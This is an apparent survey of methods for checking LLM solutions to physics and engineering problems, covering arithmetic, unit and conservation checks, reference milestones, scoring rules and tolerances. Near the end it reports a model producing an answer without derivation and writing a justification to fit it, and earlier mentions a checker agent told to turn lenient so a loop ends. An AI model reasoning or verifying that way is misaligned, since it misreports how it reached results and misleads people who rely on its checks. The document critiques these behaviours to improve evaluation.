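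The balance may also omit a loss. Suppose the problem states that the heater loses 10 kW to the room. The correct temperature rise is then 140 / 20.9 = 6.70 K, but a check that omits the loss gives a residual of 10 kW for this answer. It would accept 7.18 K, which a solver would get by overlooking the loss.

A conservation check can give the wrong result if the quantity it tests is not conserved in the problem. Suppose a 2 kg cart moving at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg cart at rest, and the two stick together. Momentum is conserved, so they move on at 2 m/s, but kinetic energy drops from 9 to 6 J because some of it turns into heat. A checker that requires kinetic energy to stay constant rejects this solution and accepts the wrong answer, 2.45 m/s. Whether a quantity can be treated as constant can also depend on the time span. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a set of tests for machine-learning weather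 models, treats the mass of dry air as constant over a forecast. It does not treat the mass of atmospheric water as constant, because evaporation adds water and precipitation removes it.

Textbooks use different sign conventions. Some write the first law of thermodynamics as ΔU = Q − W, where W is the work done by the gas, and others as ΔU = Q + W, where W is the work done on it. One solution that Yang and colleagues examined used the second form consistently and was correct, but it failed four of the nine tests because their checker used the first form. The symbol table should therefore record whether W is work done by the gas or on it.

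The physical limits used in a check can also be wrong. *Infinite Problem Generator* (Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar, 2026) gives a friction coefficient above 1 as an example of a physical impossibility, but the coefficient for rubber on dry asphalt can exceed 1.

Choosing which physical law to check is the hardest part to automate. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models added assumptions to hard problems, typically a conservation law that the problem did not give. A language model that writes the checks could make the same mistake, and its check would then confirm the solver's error. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the model the reference solution, so the method is unsuitable for new problems.

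A language-model judge may also lower its standards. *EngiAgent* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that solve open-ended engineering problems. One agent checks the others' work, including whether it satisfies basic constraints such as energy conservation. After several failed rounds, this agent is instructed to be more lenient so that the process ends. But the 125.4 kW missing from the mixer's balance is just as serious on the fifth attempt as on the first, so a program should keep its tolerance fixed and report the failure.

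A physical simulation can conserve energy perfectly and still solve the wrong problem, so a person can also write down the intended equation and have a program look for it in the solution. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, do this for input files for MOOSE, a program that simulates physical systems. Each object in such a file adds a known term to the equation, so their checker can read the equation from the file without running the simulation. It accepted all 962 harmless rewrites of correct files. Of 1,313 files with a change to the physics, it flagged 1,286 and neither flagged nor accepted the other 27. Such a tool is needed because language models often write files that run but describe a different problem from the reference. This was true of 41% to 60% of the runnable files from three models, and 68% of those from GPT-6 Sol, a newer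 model.

### Systems that test balances

Few systems test conservation relations in written solutions, and even fewer have published error rates for these tests. For example, the step checker that Zi and colleagues built has no balance check.

Yang and colleagues report the most detailed figures. They collected 147 physical laws from reference solutions, and their test programs apply the relevant ones to each problem. The solver writes its steps in pseudocode, a mixture of words and code, and a small language model translates them into Python. An average of 7.3 tests then run on each solution. Writing the test programs for all 1,080 problems cost $5.35.

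Among solutions that had a correct final answer and ran without errors, 89.7% passed every test, 5.4% passed some, and 4.9% failed all. Yang and colleagues put the rate of the opposite error, where a wrong solution passes, at 15.8%. The most common cause was a mistake in the final simplification, which came after the last quantity the program tested.

Yang and colleagues checked the tests only against final answers, not against expert labels for each step. All the solutions came from one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, during its training. The tests also mix conservation laws with force balances, equations of motion and other relations, so the reported figures do not measure how well the conservation tests did on their own.

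The system also counted unreadable work as wrong. It gave 19.4% of all solutions a score of zero, mostly because the translated code crashed (11.8%) or the program could not match the variable names (7.0%). Under the three verdicts recommended earlier, most of these would be marked "not checked".

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) added an energy or momentum check to the reward for training a model. For about 3,100 problems that include the terms of a balance equation, a program solves the equation for the answer and deducts points if the model's answer is more than 5% away. This is closer to matching a reference value than to testing the numbers in the model's solution. Training with this check and three other added reward terms gave worse results than training with a plain answer check on three of four open-ended benchmarks, and tied on the fourth. No experiment isolated the conservation check,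 so these results are weak evidence of whether it helps.

Engineering software can check balances across whole designs. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes a platform on which language-model agents design chemical plants while 466 fixed rules check their files. Some rules test whether each mass balance closes within its tolerance. If one doesn't, the platform reports the imbalance and leaves the given flow unchanged, which avoids the silent corrections that make translated solutions hard to check.

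The checks found no errors in the final version of a test design for an ammonia plant. But the furnace's heat duty was 68,616 kW in its datasheet and 69,829 kW in the process flowsheet, a 1.7% difference, and no rule compared the two numbers. Schweidtmann also planted faults in the design, and the checks caught the faults their rules covered but no others.

Conservation checks work especially well in chemistry because atoms come in whole numbers, so the counts on both sides of an equation must match exactly. In CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O, each side has one carbon, four hydrogen and four oxygen atoms. *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws* (2025) tested models that write reaction products as strings of symbols. Most of their predictions violated conservation, although the training data contained more than a million balanced reaction steps.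 These were specialised models, so the rate does not apply to general language models.

Sharan and colleagues describe the lack of conservation checks as a limitation of their system, which generated 1,335 classical mechanics problems with Python solutions. The system accepts a solution if the code runs, the result is finite, and its sign and size are reasonable. They warn that problems combining five or more formulas may still be physically implausible, such as one in which a car accelerates at 20 g. They suggest adding a constraint solver such as Z3, which checks whether a set of equations and inequalities can all be true at once.

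Z3 could find a contradiction between the stated values and an energy balance, but someone would have to supply the right balance for each problem. Z3 would also accept the car's 20 g acceleration unless someone added a limit, because a large enough force can produce it without breaking any conservation law. *WorldSolver* (2026), which tests simulations written by language models for violations of laws such as conservation of mass, acknowledges that no finite set of tests can cover every relevant physical rule.

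## Comparing intermediate quantities with a reference solution

The fourth planted error in the water problem is in step 5, where the solver uses the pipe's 80 mm diameter as its radius and calculates a cross-section of π × 0.080² = 0.0201 m². Step 6 then gives a speed of 5.0 / (988 × 0.0201) = 0.252 m/s.

Both lines pass the arithmetic and unit checks, and the mass balance closes because step 6 is based on it. A speed of 0.252 m/s is also not unusual for water in a pipe. But a program that compares the two results with the correct values, 0.005027 m² and 1.007 m/s, finds the error immediately. The cross-section is the first value to differ, which shows where the solution went wrong. Both values are off by a factor of 4, which suggests a mix-up between diameter and radius.

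### Where reference solutions come from

Templates like those of EngTrace are the most thorough source, because they compute every quantity in the solution. Domain experts wrote them by hand and took the constants from engineering handbooks. The random values can change the method as well as the numbers. In one template, the problem is to find the average time until a randomly generated pumping system fails. If the system has three pumps in series, the solution adds their failure rates, but if it has two pumps in parallel, the solution splits the lifetime into two phases. 92 of the 150 templates have at least two such solution paths, so the program has to work out the milestones separately for each problem.

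A language model can write the reference program instead. *SymPyBench* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) started from openly licensed university physics problems with known answers. Llama models replaced the numbers in each problem with variables and wrote a Python function to solve it. The team kept a function only if it reproduced the known answers when run on the original numbers, which about 88% did. The team then drew new inputs, typically 20% to 50% away from the original ones.

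Agreement on one set of numbers is a weak test of a function, because different formulas can give the same result for those numbers. Units add little protection in the example that Imani and colleagues print. The function uses Pint to convert its inputs to SI units but then calculates with numbers without units, so Pint can't detect a formula with the wrong dimensions.

New inputs can also describe an impossible situation. In the printed example, the function calculates a winch motor's resistance from the difference between the power the motor draws and the power it uses to lift a load. In one variant the motor draws 1,438.5 W, and in another the lifting takes 1,891.6 W. Combining the electrical values of the first with the mechanical values of the second would give a resistance of −2.4 Ω, and the function would return it without an error message. The EngTrace templates guard against this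 by redrawing their values until the scenario is physically valid.

SymPyBench grades only the answers to a problem's sub-questions. Its functions also compute other quantities, such as the speed of a load, which could serve as milestones.

Thermodynamics problems need properties, such as enthalpy, that have no short formula for real fluids. For ThermoQA, Düzkar used CoolProp, a free library of fluid properties, to calculate these properties for water and the refrigerant R-134a. At 13 test points, the values for water differed from published reference data by at most 0.037%.

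Expert solutions are the remaining source. Zhao and colleagues took their reference solutions from a book of solved doctoral exam problems. They used a language model to copy the key formulas from each solution and list the earlier formulas that each one depends on. They then checked the result with fixed rules, followed by a language model. The score therefore depends partly on links that a model chose between the expert's formulas.

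### How EngTrace certified its references

An error in a reference solution causes correct solutions to be marked wrong, so references need stricter checks than the solutions they grade. Gull and colleagues first ran every template 500 times with different random values. Each run had to finish without an error, produce the identical problem in a separate process, keep the required format, and print only calculations that follow from the numbers in them. All 150 templates passed. These tests can't detect a wrong formula, because a program that uses one still calculates consistently.

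Three language models then scored each template for physical plausibility, mathematical correctness and clarity, and approved 126 templates in the first pass. The team examined 45 specific claims in the models' explanations and found 34 justified, so the screen was useful for revision. It was less useful for approval, because it passed 15 templates that most of the responsible experts rejected. On a five-point scale, the models' and experts' scores differed on average by 0.19 for mathematical correctness, 0.59 for physical plausibility and 0.79 for clarity. The models apparently had more trouble judging whether a scenario was realistic and a question clear than whether the equations were right.

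To test the experts, the team planted one error in each of four real templates per branch of engineering and mixed these in with the others. One faulty template converted kilopascals to pascals with a factor of 100, and another raised the hydraulic radius in Manning's formula to the power 3/4 instead of 2/3. The experts knew that some templates were faulty but not which ones, and they caught them all.

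Another useful test compared answers with solutions that the experts had worked out by hand. Of the 504 answers that could be compared numerically, 459 agreed with the reference to within 1%, and 44 of the 45 that disagreed were rejected. Anyone who builds a smaller set of references can repeat this procedure with little effort.

The planted defects were all wrong numbers, formulas or signs, so the perfect score doesn't show that the experts would notice a missing assumption or an unrealistic scenario. One such problem came up only in the fifth round of review, when an expert objected that a template involved compressing organic compounds at temperatures where they would decompose.

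### Matching milestones

In EngTrace, a milestone is a value that the template computes and the reference solution states, but the question does not give. The program skips milestones equal to 0, 1 or 2 because these numbers appear in almost any text. It looks for the others as follows.

1. Read every number in the response.
2. Multiply each number by a fixed list of unit factors: 1, 60, 100, 1,000, 3,600, a million, a billion, and the inverses of these.
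3. Count a milestone as reached if any of the products is within 0.5% of it.

The factors allow a solver to write millimetres instead of metres or hours instead of seconds. But the program doesn't check the unit beside the number, the name of the quantity or the step it appears in, so it can miss the planted unit error. The solver's temperature rise of 7,177 K, divided by 1,000, is 7.177, so the program would count the correct rise as reached. It would detect the error only in the outlet temperature, which comes to 7,221 °C.

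Numbers can also match by coincidence. In the water problem, dividing the mass flow of 5.0 kg/s by 1,000 gives 0.0050, which is 0.53% below the pipe's cross-section of 0.005027 m². A tolerance of 0.5% just excludes this match. At 1%, the solver who confused the diameter with the radius would get credit for the right cross-section. At 2%, the density of 988 kg/m³, also divided by 1,000, would match the speed of 1.007 m/s.

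To measure how often responses match milestones by accident, Gull and colleagues compared each response with the milestones of another problem from the same template. The two problems have different numbers, so most matches are accidental. The match rate in this comparison is the chance floor, which was 10% to 18% for wrong answers, depending on the model.

The team used a similar comparison to choose the tolerance. The table shows how much higher a response's coverage (the share of milestones it reaches) was for its own problem than for other problems from the same template. A larger difference is better.

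| Tolerance | Unit factors | Difference in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Yes | 0.697 |
| 0.5% | Yes | 0.705 |
| 0.5% | No | 0.696 |
| 1% | Yes | 0.653 |
| 2% | Yes | 0.568 |

The unit factors contribute very little here. A checker that reads and converts units could drop the factors and would no longer accept 7,177 K.

A language-model judge, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, reviews the milestones that the program can't find. It receives the question, the response, and each milestone's name and correct value, and classifies the milestone as reached in another form, not needed, or not obtained. The judge classified 11% to 24% of all milestones, depending on the model under test.

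A milestone earns credit only if the judge labels it "reached". The team had tested the judge on 88 false milestones, made by multiplying real values by 1.37. The judge labeled none of them "reached" but labeled 22 "not needed", so giving credit for "not needed" would have rewarded values that no correct solution contains.

The gas viscosity problem from an earlier section shows the whole procedure. Its reference solution has seven milestones, one of which is the molar mass times the temperature, 62,805.8. The model worked in kilograms instead of grams and wrote 62.8058, which matches when multiplied by 1,000. The judge marked two more milestones as reached, two as unnecessary, and the last two, including the viscosity itself, as missed. Coverage is 3/7, or 43%. Leaving out the two unnecessary milestones would raise it to 3/5.

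### Coverage in right and wrong answers

Gull and colleagues report coverage for all responses and for wrong answers. The best models answered nearly every question correctly, so their overall coverage is almost the same as their coverage for right answers. The third column excludes milestones that the judge considered unnecessary for the solver's route.

| Model | Coverage, all responses | Excluding unneeded milestones | Coverage, wrong answers | Wrong answers |
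|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89.9% | 98.2% | 66.7% | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89.2% | 97.2% | 68.9% | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.2% | 95.6% | 61.6% | 173 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.2% | 87.2% | 46.5% | 335 |

The two best models missed 8% to 10% of the milestones overall but only about 2% of those they needed. Their gaps mostly reflect how they solve a problem and how much they write down. Differences of a few points in coverage between strong models are therefore weak evidence of differences in the quality of their reasoning. Counting the final answer as a milestone also raises the figures. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5's overall coverage falls to 85.9% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's to 82.2%.

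A missing milestone in a wrong answer can show a reader where to start looking for the error. The judge found at least one missing milestone in 63% to 78% of the wrong answers from the four weakest models, but in only 20% of those from Claude Sonnet 5. More than half of Sonnet 5's wrong answers contained every milestone. An answer can contain every milestone and still be wrong partly because the tolerance is stricter for final answers than for milestones, and because some questions prescribe how to round. Sonnet 5 gave only 20 wrong answers, so its percentages are rough.

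### Turning matches into a score

The water problem has six milestones. The table lists what each one depends on, apart from the problem data, and assigns each a weight in the style of ThermoQA.

| Milestone | Value | Depends on | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass flow | 5.0 kg/s | – | 1 |
| Temperature after mixing | 44 °C | Mass flow | 3 |
| Temperature rise | 7.18 K | Mass flow | 3 |
| Outlet temperature | 51.18 °C | Temperature after mixing, temperature rise | 5 |
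| Cross-section | 0.005027 m² | – | 1 |
| Speed | 1.007 m/s | Mass flow, cross-section | 5 |

With equal weights, the score is simply the share of milestones reached, as in EngTrace.

Düzkar instead adds up the weights of the correct steps and divides by the total weight. One ThermoQA question, about a power plant with a gas turbine and a steam turbine, has 23 steps. Fifteen are fluid properties at various points and have a weight of 1 each, six are results for single components and have a weight of 3 each, and two are final results and have a weight of 5 each. A solution that gets only the 15 properties right scores 15/43, or 35%. With equal weights, it would score 65% without having analysed the plant.

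Weighting the steps can raise scores on longer questions. Grok 4 scored 82.2% on component questions that asked only for an energy balance, but 94.3% on longer versions that also asked about entropy and lost work. Düzkar attributes this to the extra steps, which have high weights but often need only a simple formula and values the model already has. Scores are therefore comparable only between solutions to the same questions.

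PRISM-Physics compares formulas using the matching method described earlier. Zhao and colleagues arrange the reference formulas in a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops. A matched formula earns credit, and so does every formula it depends on, directly or through others. The score is the share of reference formulas that earn credit. The assumption is that a solver who derives a late result must have worked through the earlier ones, even without writing them down.

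A simpler rule would give credit for everything that appears before a matched quantity in the reference solution. In the water problem, a solver who got both temperatures wrong would then get full marks if the speed in step 6 was correct. The graph prevents this because the speed depends only on the mass flow and the cross-section.

Here is how the three rules score five solutions to the water problem.

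| Solution | Equal weights | Weights of 1, 3 and 5 | PRISM-Physics rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the diameter as the radius | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Uses the plain average in the mixer | 67% | 56% | 67% |
| States only the two correct final answers | 33% | 56% | 100% |
| Has errors that cancel: 50 °C after mixing, then a rise of 1.18 K | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Finds the outlet temperature from one energy balance over the mixer and heater | 67% | 67% | 100% |

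The last two solutions get the same score under every rule, although one contains two errors and the other is correct. Neither contains 44 °C or 7.18 K, and no rule checks what a solution has in place of a missing value. To tell them apart, a program needs a symbol table to recognise that the 50 °C is meant to be the temperature after mixing.

In PRISM-Physics, every formula in the graph must lead to a final answer, so a solution with all the right final answers scores 100% even if its steps contain mistakes. The score adds information to final-answer grading only when a final answer is wrong. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 29.4% of the problems and had an average score of 54.1%, so its wrong solutions must have averaged about 35%.

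### The optimality theorem

Zhao and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one that meets three conditions:

- Every matched formula gets credit.
- If a formula gets credit, so does everything it depends on.
- No other formula gets credit.

The proof is short because the conditions already describe the rule. The first two ensure that a solver gets at least the credit the rule gives, and the third ensures that the solver gets no more than that. The theorem doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Their accuracy depends on whether the second condition is fair and on two assumptions about how formulas justify one another.

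The first assumption is that whenever some set of formulas justifies another formula, a single member of the set is enough. For scoring, this means that a later formula can justify an earlier one on its own. (The formal definition in the paper has the justification running from earlier to later formulas, but its explanatory remark and its scoring rule use the opposite direction.)

Real solutions break this assumption in two ways. A solver can reach a later result without the earlier one, as the solution with the cancelling errors does. The rule then gives credit for 44 °C to someone who wrote 50 °C. There are also formulas that follow only from two others together. Suppose a string connects a block of mass m₁ on a smooth table to a hanging block of mass m₂. With T for the tension and a for the acceleration, Newton's second law gives

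T = m₁a and m₂g − T = m₂a.

Adding the two equations gives m₂g = (m₁ + m₂)a. An examiner might treat this sum as implied once a solver has written both equations, but neither equation implies it alone, so the graph cannot represent this implication.

The second assumption is that the links follow the logical order of the reference solution. The reference easily satisfies this, but a model may work in another order. For example, it could find the outlet temperature from one balance over the mixer and heater, then subtract 44 °C to get the temperature rise. In that solution, the rise depends on the outlet temperature instead of the other way round.

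The rule is still a reasonable measure of how far a solver got towards the answer. It is unsuitable for finding errors, because it can credit a step that the solution gets wrong. A program meant to find errors should report only the formulas it matched and mark values that contradict the reference.

### Choosing a tolerance

ThermoQA originally accepted a value within 2% of the reference or within 0.5 of it, whichever was more lenient. The absolute tolerance of 0.5 is harmless for an enthalpy of 2,586 kJ/kg, but it allows any value up to 0.90 for an efficiency of 0.40. Düzkar found that it passed errors of more than 20% on quantities between 0 and 1, and reduced the tolerance to 0.02 for dimensionless quantities. That still allows an error of 5% on an efficiency of 0.40.

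The change does not cover small quantities that have units. One question asks for the properties of water at 402 °C and 25.3 MPa, where the specific volume is 0.005994 m³/kg. As published, the rule would accept 0.5 m³/kg, about 83 times the correct value. An absolute tolerance makes sense only if someone sets it separately for each quantity and unit.

A relative tolerance on a temperature depends on where the scale starts, as it did in the energy balance. The plain average in the mixer is 13.6% too high in degrees Celsius but only 1.9% too high in kelvin. Taking the percentage of a temperature difference is safer. The mixed water is 24 K warmer than the cold stream, so a 2% tolerance is about 0.5 K.

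A value within tolerance can also lead to a later value outside it. Suppose steam enters a turbine with an enthalpy of 3,200 kJ/kg and leaves with 2,400 kJ/kg, so the turbine delivers 800 kJ/kg of work. A solution that uses 3,260 kJ/kg at the inlet is within 2% of the correct enthalpy, but gives 860 kJ/kg of work, 7.5% too high. A program with a 2% tolerance accepts the wrong enthalpy and then rejects the work, even though the subtraction is correct. Values need a tighter tolerance if a later step subtracts them from others of similar size.

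EngTrace also allows for rounding. It accepts a final answer that is within 0.2% of the reference or within one unit of the last digit shown in either value, but the tolerance based on the solver's last digit cannot exceed 1% of the reference. For example, a solver may write 1.0 m/s instead of 1.007 m/s. The rule is slightly too loose. In one problem, it accepted 3.44 minutes when the reference was 3.45, although the unrounded value of 3.4475 rounds to 3.45. EngTrace also ignores signs because conventions differ. For example, one solver may write a downward deflection as negative while another writes it as positive. Requiring the right sign would have lowered 310 verdicts on 20 templates.

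The exact percentage tolerance mattered little for ranking models. When Gull and colleagues halved it, one pair of models swapped places, and when they doubled it, two pairs did. The differences within these pairs had been no larger than chance could explain. Someone checking a single design calculation can't rely on averaging over many problems and should base the tolerance on how much error the design can bear.

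### Mismatched property tables

Two solvers can use correct data and still get different values. If the water problem did not supply the specific heat, one solver might use 4.18 kJ/(kg K) and another 4.20. The temperature rise would then be 7.18 K or 7.14 K, a difference of 0.5%, which is the whole tolerance for milestones. The question should supply such data or name the table to use.

Enthalpy causes larger differences because only changes in it have physical meaning, and each table sets its own zero. For air, Düzkar found that CoolProp's values were about 126 kJ/kg away from those in a standard textbook. At 300 K, that is about 40% of the value a student would read from the textbook, which is about 300 kJ/kg. ThermoQA therefore calculates values for air from the polynomials behind the textbook table. For R-134a, each question states the convention, which is 200 kJ/kg for saturated liquid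 at 0 °C. Models still often gave values that fit a different convention.

Marking these values wrong is fair, since the question specified the zero point. But the error doesn't change the calculated work of a compressor, which depends only on the difference between two enthalpies. If every enthalpy in a solution is off by the same amount, the solver probably used another zero point. A program can easily test for this and report it separately from a wrong property.

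### Valid alternative routes

A reference solution describes one way to solve a problem. In the vorticity problem mentioned earlier, the model that began by simplifying the formula never stated two of the three milestones, so its coverage was only 1/3 even though its answer was right.

EngTrace's judge can identify unneeded milestones, and excluding them gives this solution full coverage. But the judge's rulings are uncertain, as its test with the 88 false values showed. The PRISM-Physics rule gives full credit without a judge, but only because the final answer is right. If the model had made an error in the last step, it would have lost credit for every earlier step that the reference solves differently.

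Writing several reference solutions helps when a problem has a few common solution methods. The program scores the model's solution against each reference and keeps the best score. This also makes chance matches more likely, so the chance floor needs to be calculated in the same way.

Even without more reference solutions, a program can use the three verdicts described earlier. If a solution leaves out the temperature after mixing, the program marks that milestone "not checked", but if the solution gives 50 °C, the program marks the step as failed.

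### Credit after an earlier error

The solver who confused the diameter with the radius has two wrong values but made only one mistake. The speed follows correctly from the wrong cross-section. Teachers often give credit for such a step, and a program can do the same by repeating the reference calculation with the solver's own value:

```
def close(value, expected, tolerance=0.005):
    return abs(value - expected) <= tolerance * abs(expected)

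stated_area, stated_speed = 0.0201, 0.252
speed_from_own_area = 5.0 / (988 * stated_area)   # 0.2518

close(stated_speed, 1.007)                 # False
close(stated_speed, speed_from_own_area)   # True
```

The first comparison shows that the speed is wrong, and the second shows that the error came from an earlier step. This works only if the reference is a program or a set of formulas, and if the checker can identify which number is the cross-section. An early error can also make the rest of the problem easier, for instance by removing a term. The later steps then deserve less credit than the comparison suggests.

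Neither EngTrace nor ThermoQA recalculates values in this way, so one mistake can make a solver miss several milestones. In ThermoQA's questions about whole power and refrigeration cycles, the outlet enthalpy of a real machine depends on that of an ideal one. Errors in the two had a correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean they always occur together), so a solver who gets the ideal value wrong nearly always loses credit for both.

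Some graders are designed so that an early error lowers the marks for later work. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) describes EngJudge, which grades solutions to engineering problems with diagrams. A language model assigns a score from 0 to 10 to each of eight stages of a solution, such as assumptions, choice of equations and algebra. A program then multiplies each stage's score by the average score of the stages it depends on and divides by 10.

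If a faultless stage depends on two others with scores of 10 and 4, its score falls to 10 × 7 / 10 = 7. Small deductions compound, so four stages in a chain that would each get 8 on their own get 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. Without this adjustment, the average score of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 2.87 to 4.12.

Wasiq and colleagues argue that a step shouldn't get full credit if it rests on an invalid one. This is sensible if the score is meant to show how far to trust a result. But it can count one mistake twice, first when the judge marks down a later stage for its wrong numbers and again when the program multiplies the scores. It also lowers a solver's score for using the flow equation even when the solver applied it correctly to a wrong cross-section.

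An engineer who needs the speed has to know that 0.252 m/s is wrong, while a developer may want to know that the model handled step 6 correctly. A checker can serve both by recording separately, for every milestone, whether the value agrees with the reference and whether it follows from the solution's own earlier values.

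## Errors that the checks miss

The fifth planted error in the water problem is the rule stated in step 6, that volume flow is mass flow times density. The solver then correctly divides mass flow by density, 5.0 / 988 = 0.00506 m³/s, and divides the result by the cross-section to get 1.007 m/s, so every number is right.

The mistake doesn't affect this answer, but it will affect anyone who reuses the rule. Multiplying 5.0 by 988 gives 4,940, almost a million times the correct value.

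### Five errors and four checks

| Planted error | Arithmetic | Units | Conservation | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 / 20.9 = 7.71 K | Caught: the result should be 7.18 | Missed: kelvin is the right unit | Caught: the heater balance is off by 11.1 kW | Caught: 7.71 K is 7.4% too high |
| 150,000 / (5.0 × 4.18) = 7,177 K | Missed: the division is right | Caught if the program tracks the factor of 1,000 | Caught if the program converts units first | Caught unless the program ignores factors of 1,000 |
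| (80 + 20) / 2 = 50 °C | Missed: the average is right | Missed: the result is a temperature | Caught: 125.4 kW has no source | Caught: the reference value is 44 °C |
| π × 0.080² = 0.0201 m² | Missed: the product is right | Missed: the result is an area | Missed: the solver chose the speed to fit this area | Caught: the area is four times too large |
| "Mass flow times density", then 5.0 / 988 | Missed: the division is right | Missed if the program tests only the calculation | Missed: the flow is right | Missed: every value matches |

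The conservation check in the second row can miss the error if it uses the solver's numbers without their units, because 5.0 × 4.18 × 7,177 is almost equal to 150,000.

Whether a program catches the error in the last row depends on how much of the step it reads. If the solver writes the rule as a formula, V̇ = ṁρ, a program can catch the error by checking dimensions, because the right side has dimensions of mass²/(length³·time) and a volume flow has dimensions of length³/time. It can also substitute the values, which gives 4,940 instead of 0.00506. Both tests need a record that stores the formula separately from the calculation, as the section on parsing recommends.

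A rule stated in words is harder to test because a language model has to translate it first, and the model may correct the rule to match the calculation 5.0 / 988 without reporting the change.

### EngTrace's test with misstated rules

Gull and colleagues tested this weakness by planting one error in each of 120 error-free solutions. In 60 of them, they changed one digit of a displayed intermediate value. In the other 60, they misstated a rule, formula or criterion and left every digit unchanged.

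One of these solutions calculates the hydraulic radius R of a channel from the area A of the flow and the length P of wall that the flow touches. The original step is R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m. The version with the planted error inverts the formula but keeps the same numbers, giving R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m.

EngTrace's deterministic checks flagged none of the 60 misstated rules. These checks mainly test numbers, and the numbers had not changed. Other deterministic checks could catch some of these errors. For example, a dimension check would reject P / A as a formula for a radius because P / A has the dimension of 1/length. But neither that check nor substitution would catch a misstated criterion. A solver might claim that pipe flow is laminar above a Reynolds number of about 2,300, then correctly call a flow at 1,500 laminar.

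The team also gave the steps to four language-model judges. Each judge assessed the planted step and the original in separate calls. An error counted as caught only if the judge flagged the planted step but not the original.

| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Changed digits caught | Original steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
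| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 111 |
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 0 of 120 |

(MiMo-V2.5-Pro failed to reply to 17 calls, so its totals are smaller.)

No judge labelled more than about a third of the misstated rules as errors. The prompt also offered the label "other" for nonsensical or irrelevant steps, and counting that label as a catch raises the highest figure to 33 of 60. The judges received EngTrace's usual prompt, which includes the question and the reference steps, so they probably didn't miss the errors for lack of information. They may have relied on the numbers, which all agreed with the reference. Newer judges may do better.

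The number of errors caught also depends on how a system selects steps for the judge. EngTrace's judged step check sends the judge every step that the arithmetic check has not flagged, and it caught 19 of the 60 misstated rules. An alternative design caught nine. It first matched steps to the reference by their numbers and wording, then consulted a panel of judges about only some of the unmatched steps.

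Gull and colleagues also tested the checks on errors that models had made themselves. In solutions with correct answers, the arithmetic and judged step checks together found 36% of the 178 wrong steps that experts had marked. About 70% of the flags marked real errors. When the team included solutions with wrong answers, the share of wrong steps found rose to 60%.

The 36% figure is weak evidence about misstated rules, because 175 of the 178 wrong steps were calculation slips. Conceptual errors may be rare in solutions with correct answers to problems of this kind. The experts may also have overlooked some, since a reader who is following the numbers has little reason to stop at a line that misstates a rule.

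### How other errors get through

The checks can also miss a solver's use of the right formula with the wrong variable. Suppose the solver in step 3 of the water problem uses the flow of the hot stream, 2.0 kg/s, instead of the total flow. The temperature rise becomes 150 / (2.0 × 4.18) = 17.94 K. The arithmetic and units are correct, and an energy balance closes if it takes the flow from the solver's own step. The balance exposes the error only if it uses the total flow of 5.0 kg/s, which leaves a residual of about 225 kW.

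A solution may also use a law where it doesn't apply. If the heater delivered 3,000 kW, the formula in step 3 would give a rise of 143.5 K and an outlet temperature of 187.5 °C. At atmospheric pressure the water would start to boil at 100 °C, so part of the heat would produce steam and the formula would no longer hold. The energy balance would not reveal the error because it uses the same formula. A law's equation doesn't include the conditions under which it holds, so someone has to store them with it, in this case as a maximum temperature.

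Models sometimes answer problems that have no valid solution. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The prompt did not warn the models about this. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of their 90 replies. Such a reply can have correct arithmetic and consistent units, and there is no correct answer to compare it with.

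A deterministic check can't detect an assumption that the solver left unstated. Step 6 assumes that water fills the whole pipe. In a half-full pipe the water would flow at about 2.01 m/s, but the solution would read the same whether or not the solver had considered this. A person can list the required assumptions for each problem and have a judge look for them.

Two errors can cancel and leave the final answer correct. Suppose the solver converts 150 kW to 15,000 W and 4.18 kJ/(kg K) to 418 J/(kg K). Both values are ten times too small, so the calculated temperature rise is still 15,000 / (5.0 × 418) = 7.18 K. The arithmetic is right, the dimensions agree, every milestone matches, and an energy balance with the solver's values closes. To find the errors, a program has to compare each converted value with the data in the problem.

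The checks also miss skipped steps. If a solver writes only the problem data and a speed of 1.007 m/s, the arithmetic check has no calculation to recompute, and Zhao and colleagues' scoring rule still gives credit for the missing steps that lead to the speed.

Finally, a model may already have the answer and write a justification to fit it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* describes a small model that had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed attempts, the model proposed the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It tested the pair only for n = 1, where the equation becomes 1 + 1 = 2 − 1 + 1, and concluded that the pair was a solution. An arithmetic check would pass that line. In a later line, the model confused applying f twice with squaring n, but the check would skip that line because it contains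 symbols.

In the answer-only experiment mentioned in the first section, the 64 most likely candidates included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had contained such a jump, compared with 63% for other kinds of unsound reasoning. According to the paper, memorised answers are likely part of the explanation. Changing the numbers in the problem is a useful test for this because a memorised answer will no longer fit.

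Four annotators sorted the unsound reasoning behind this model's correct answers into six categories.

| Kind of unsound reasoning | Cases |
|---|---|
| An operation without a check of its conditions, such as dividing by x when x might be zero | 34 |
| A wrong method that gives the right number by coincidence | 22 |
| A general rule drawn from a few examples | 21 |
| A jump to the correct result | 21 |
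| An unproved assumption that happens to be true | 18 |
| An error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

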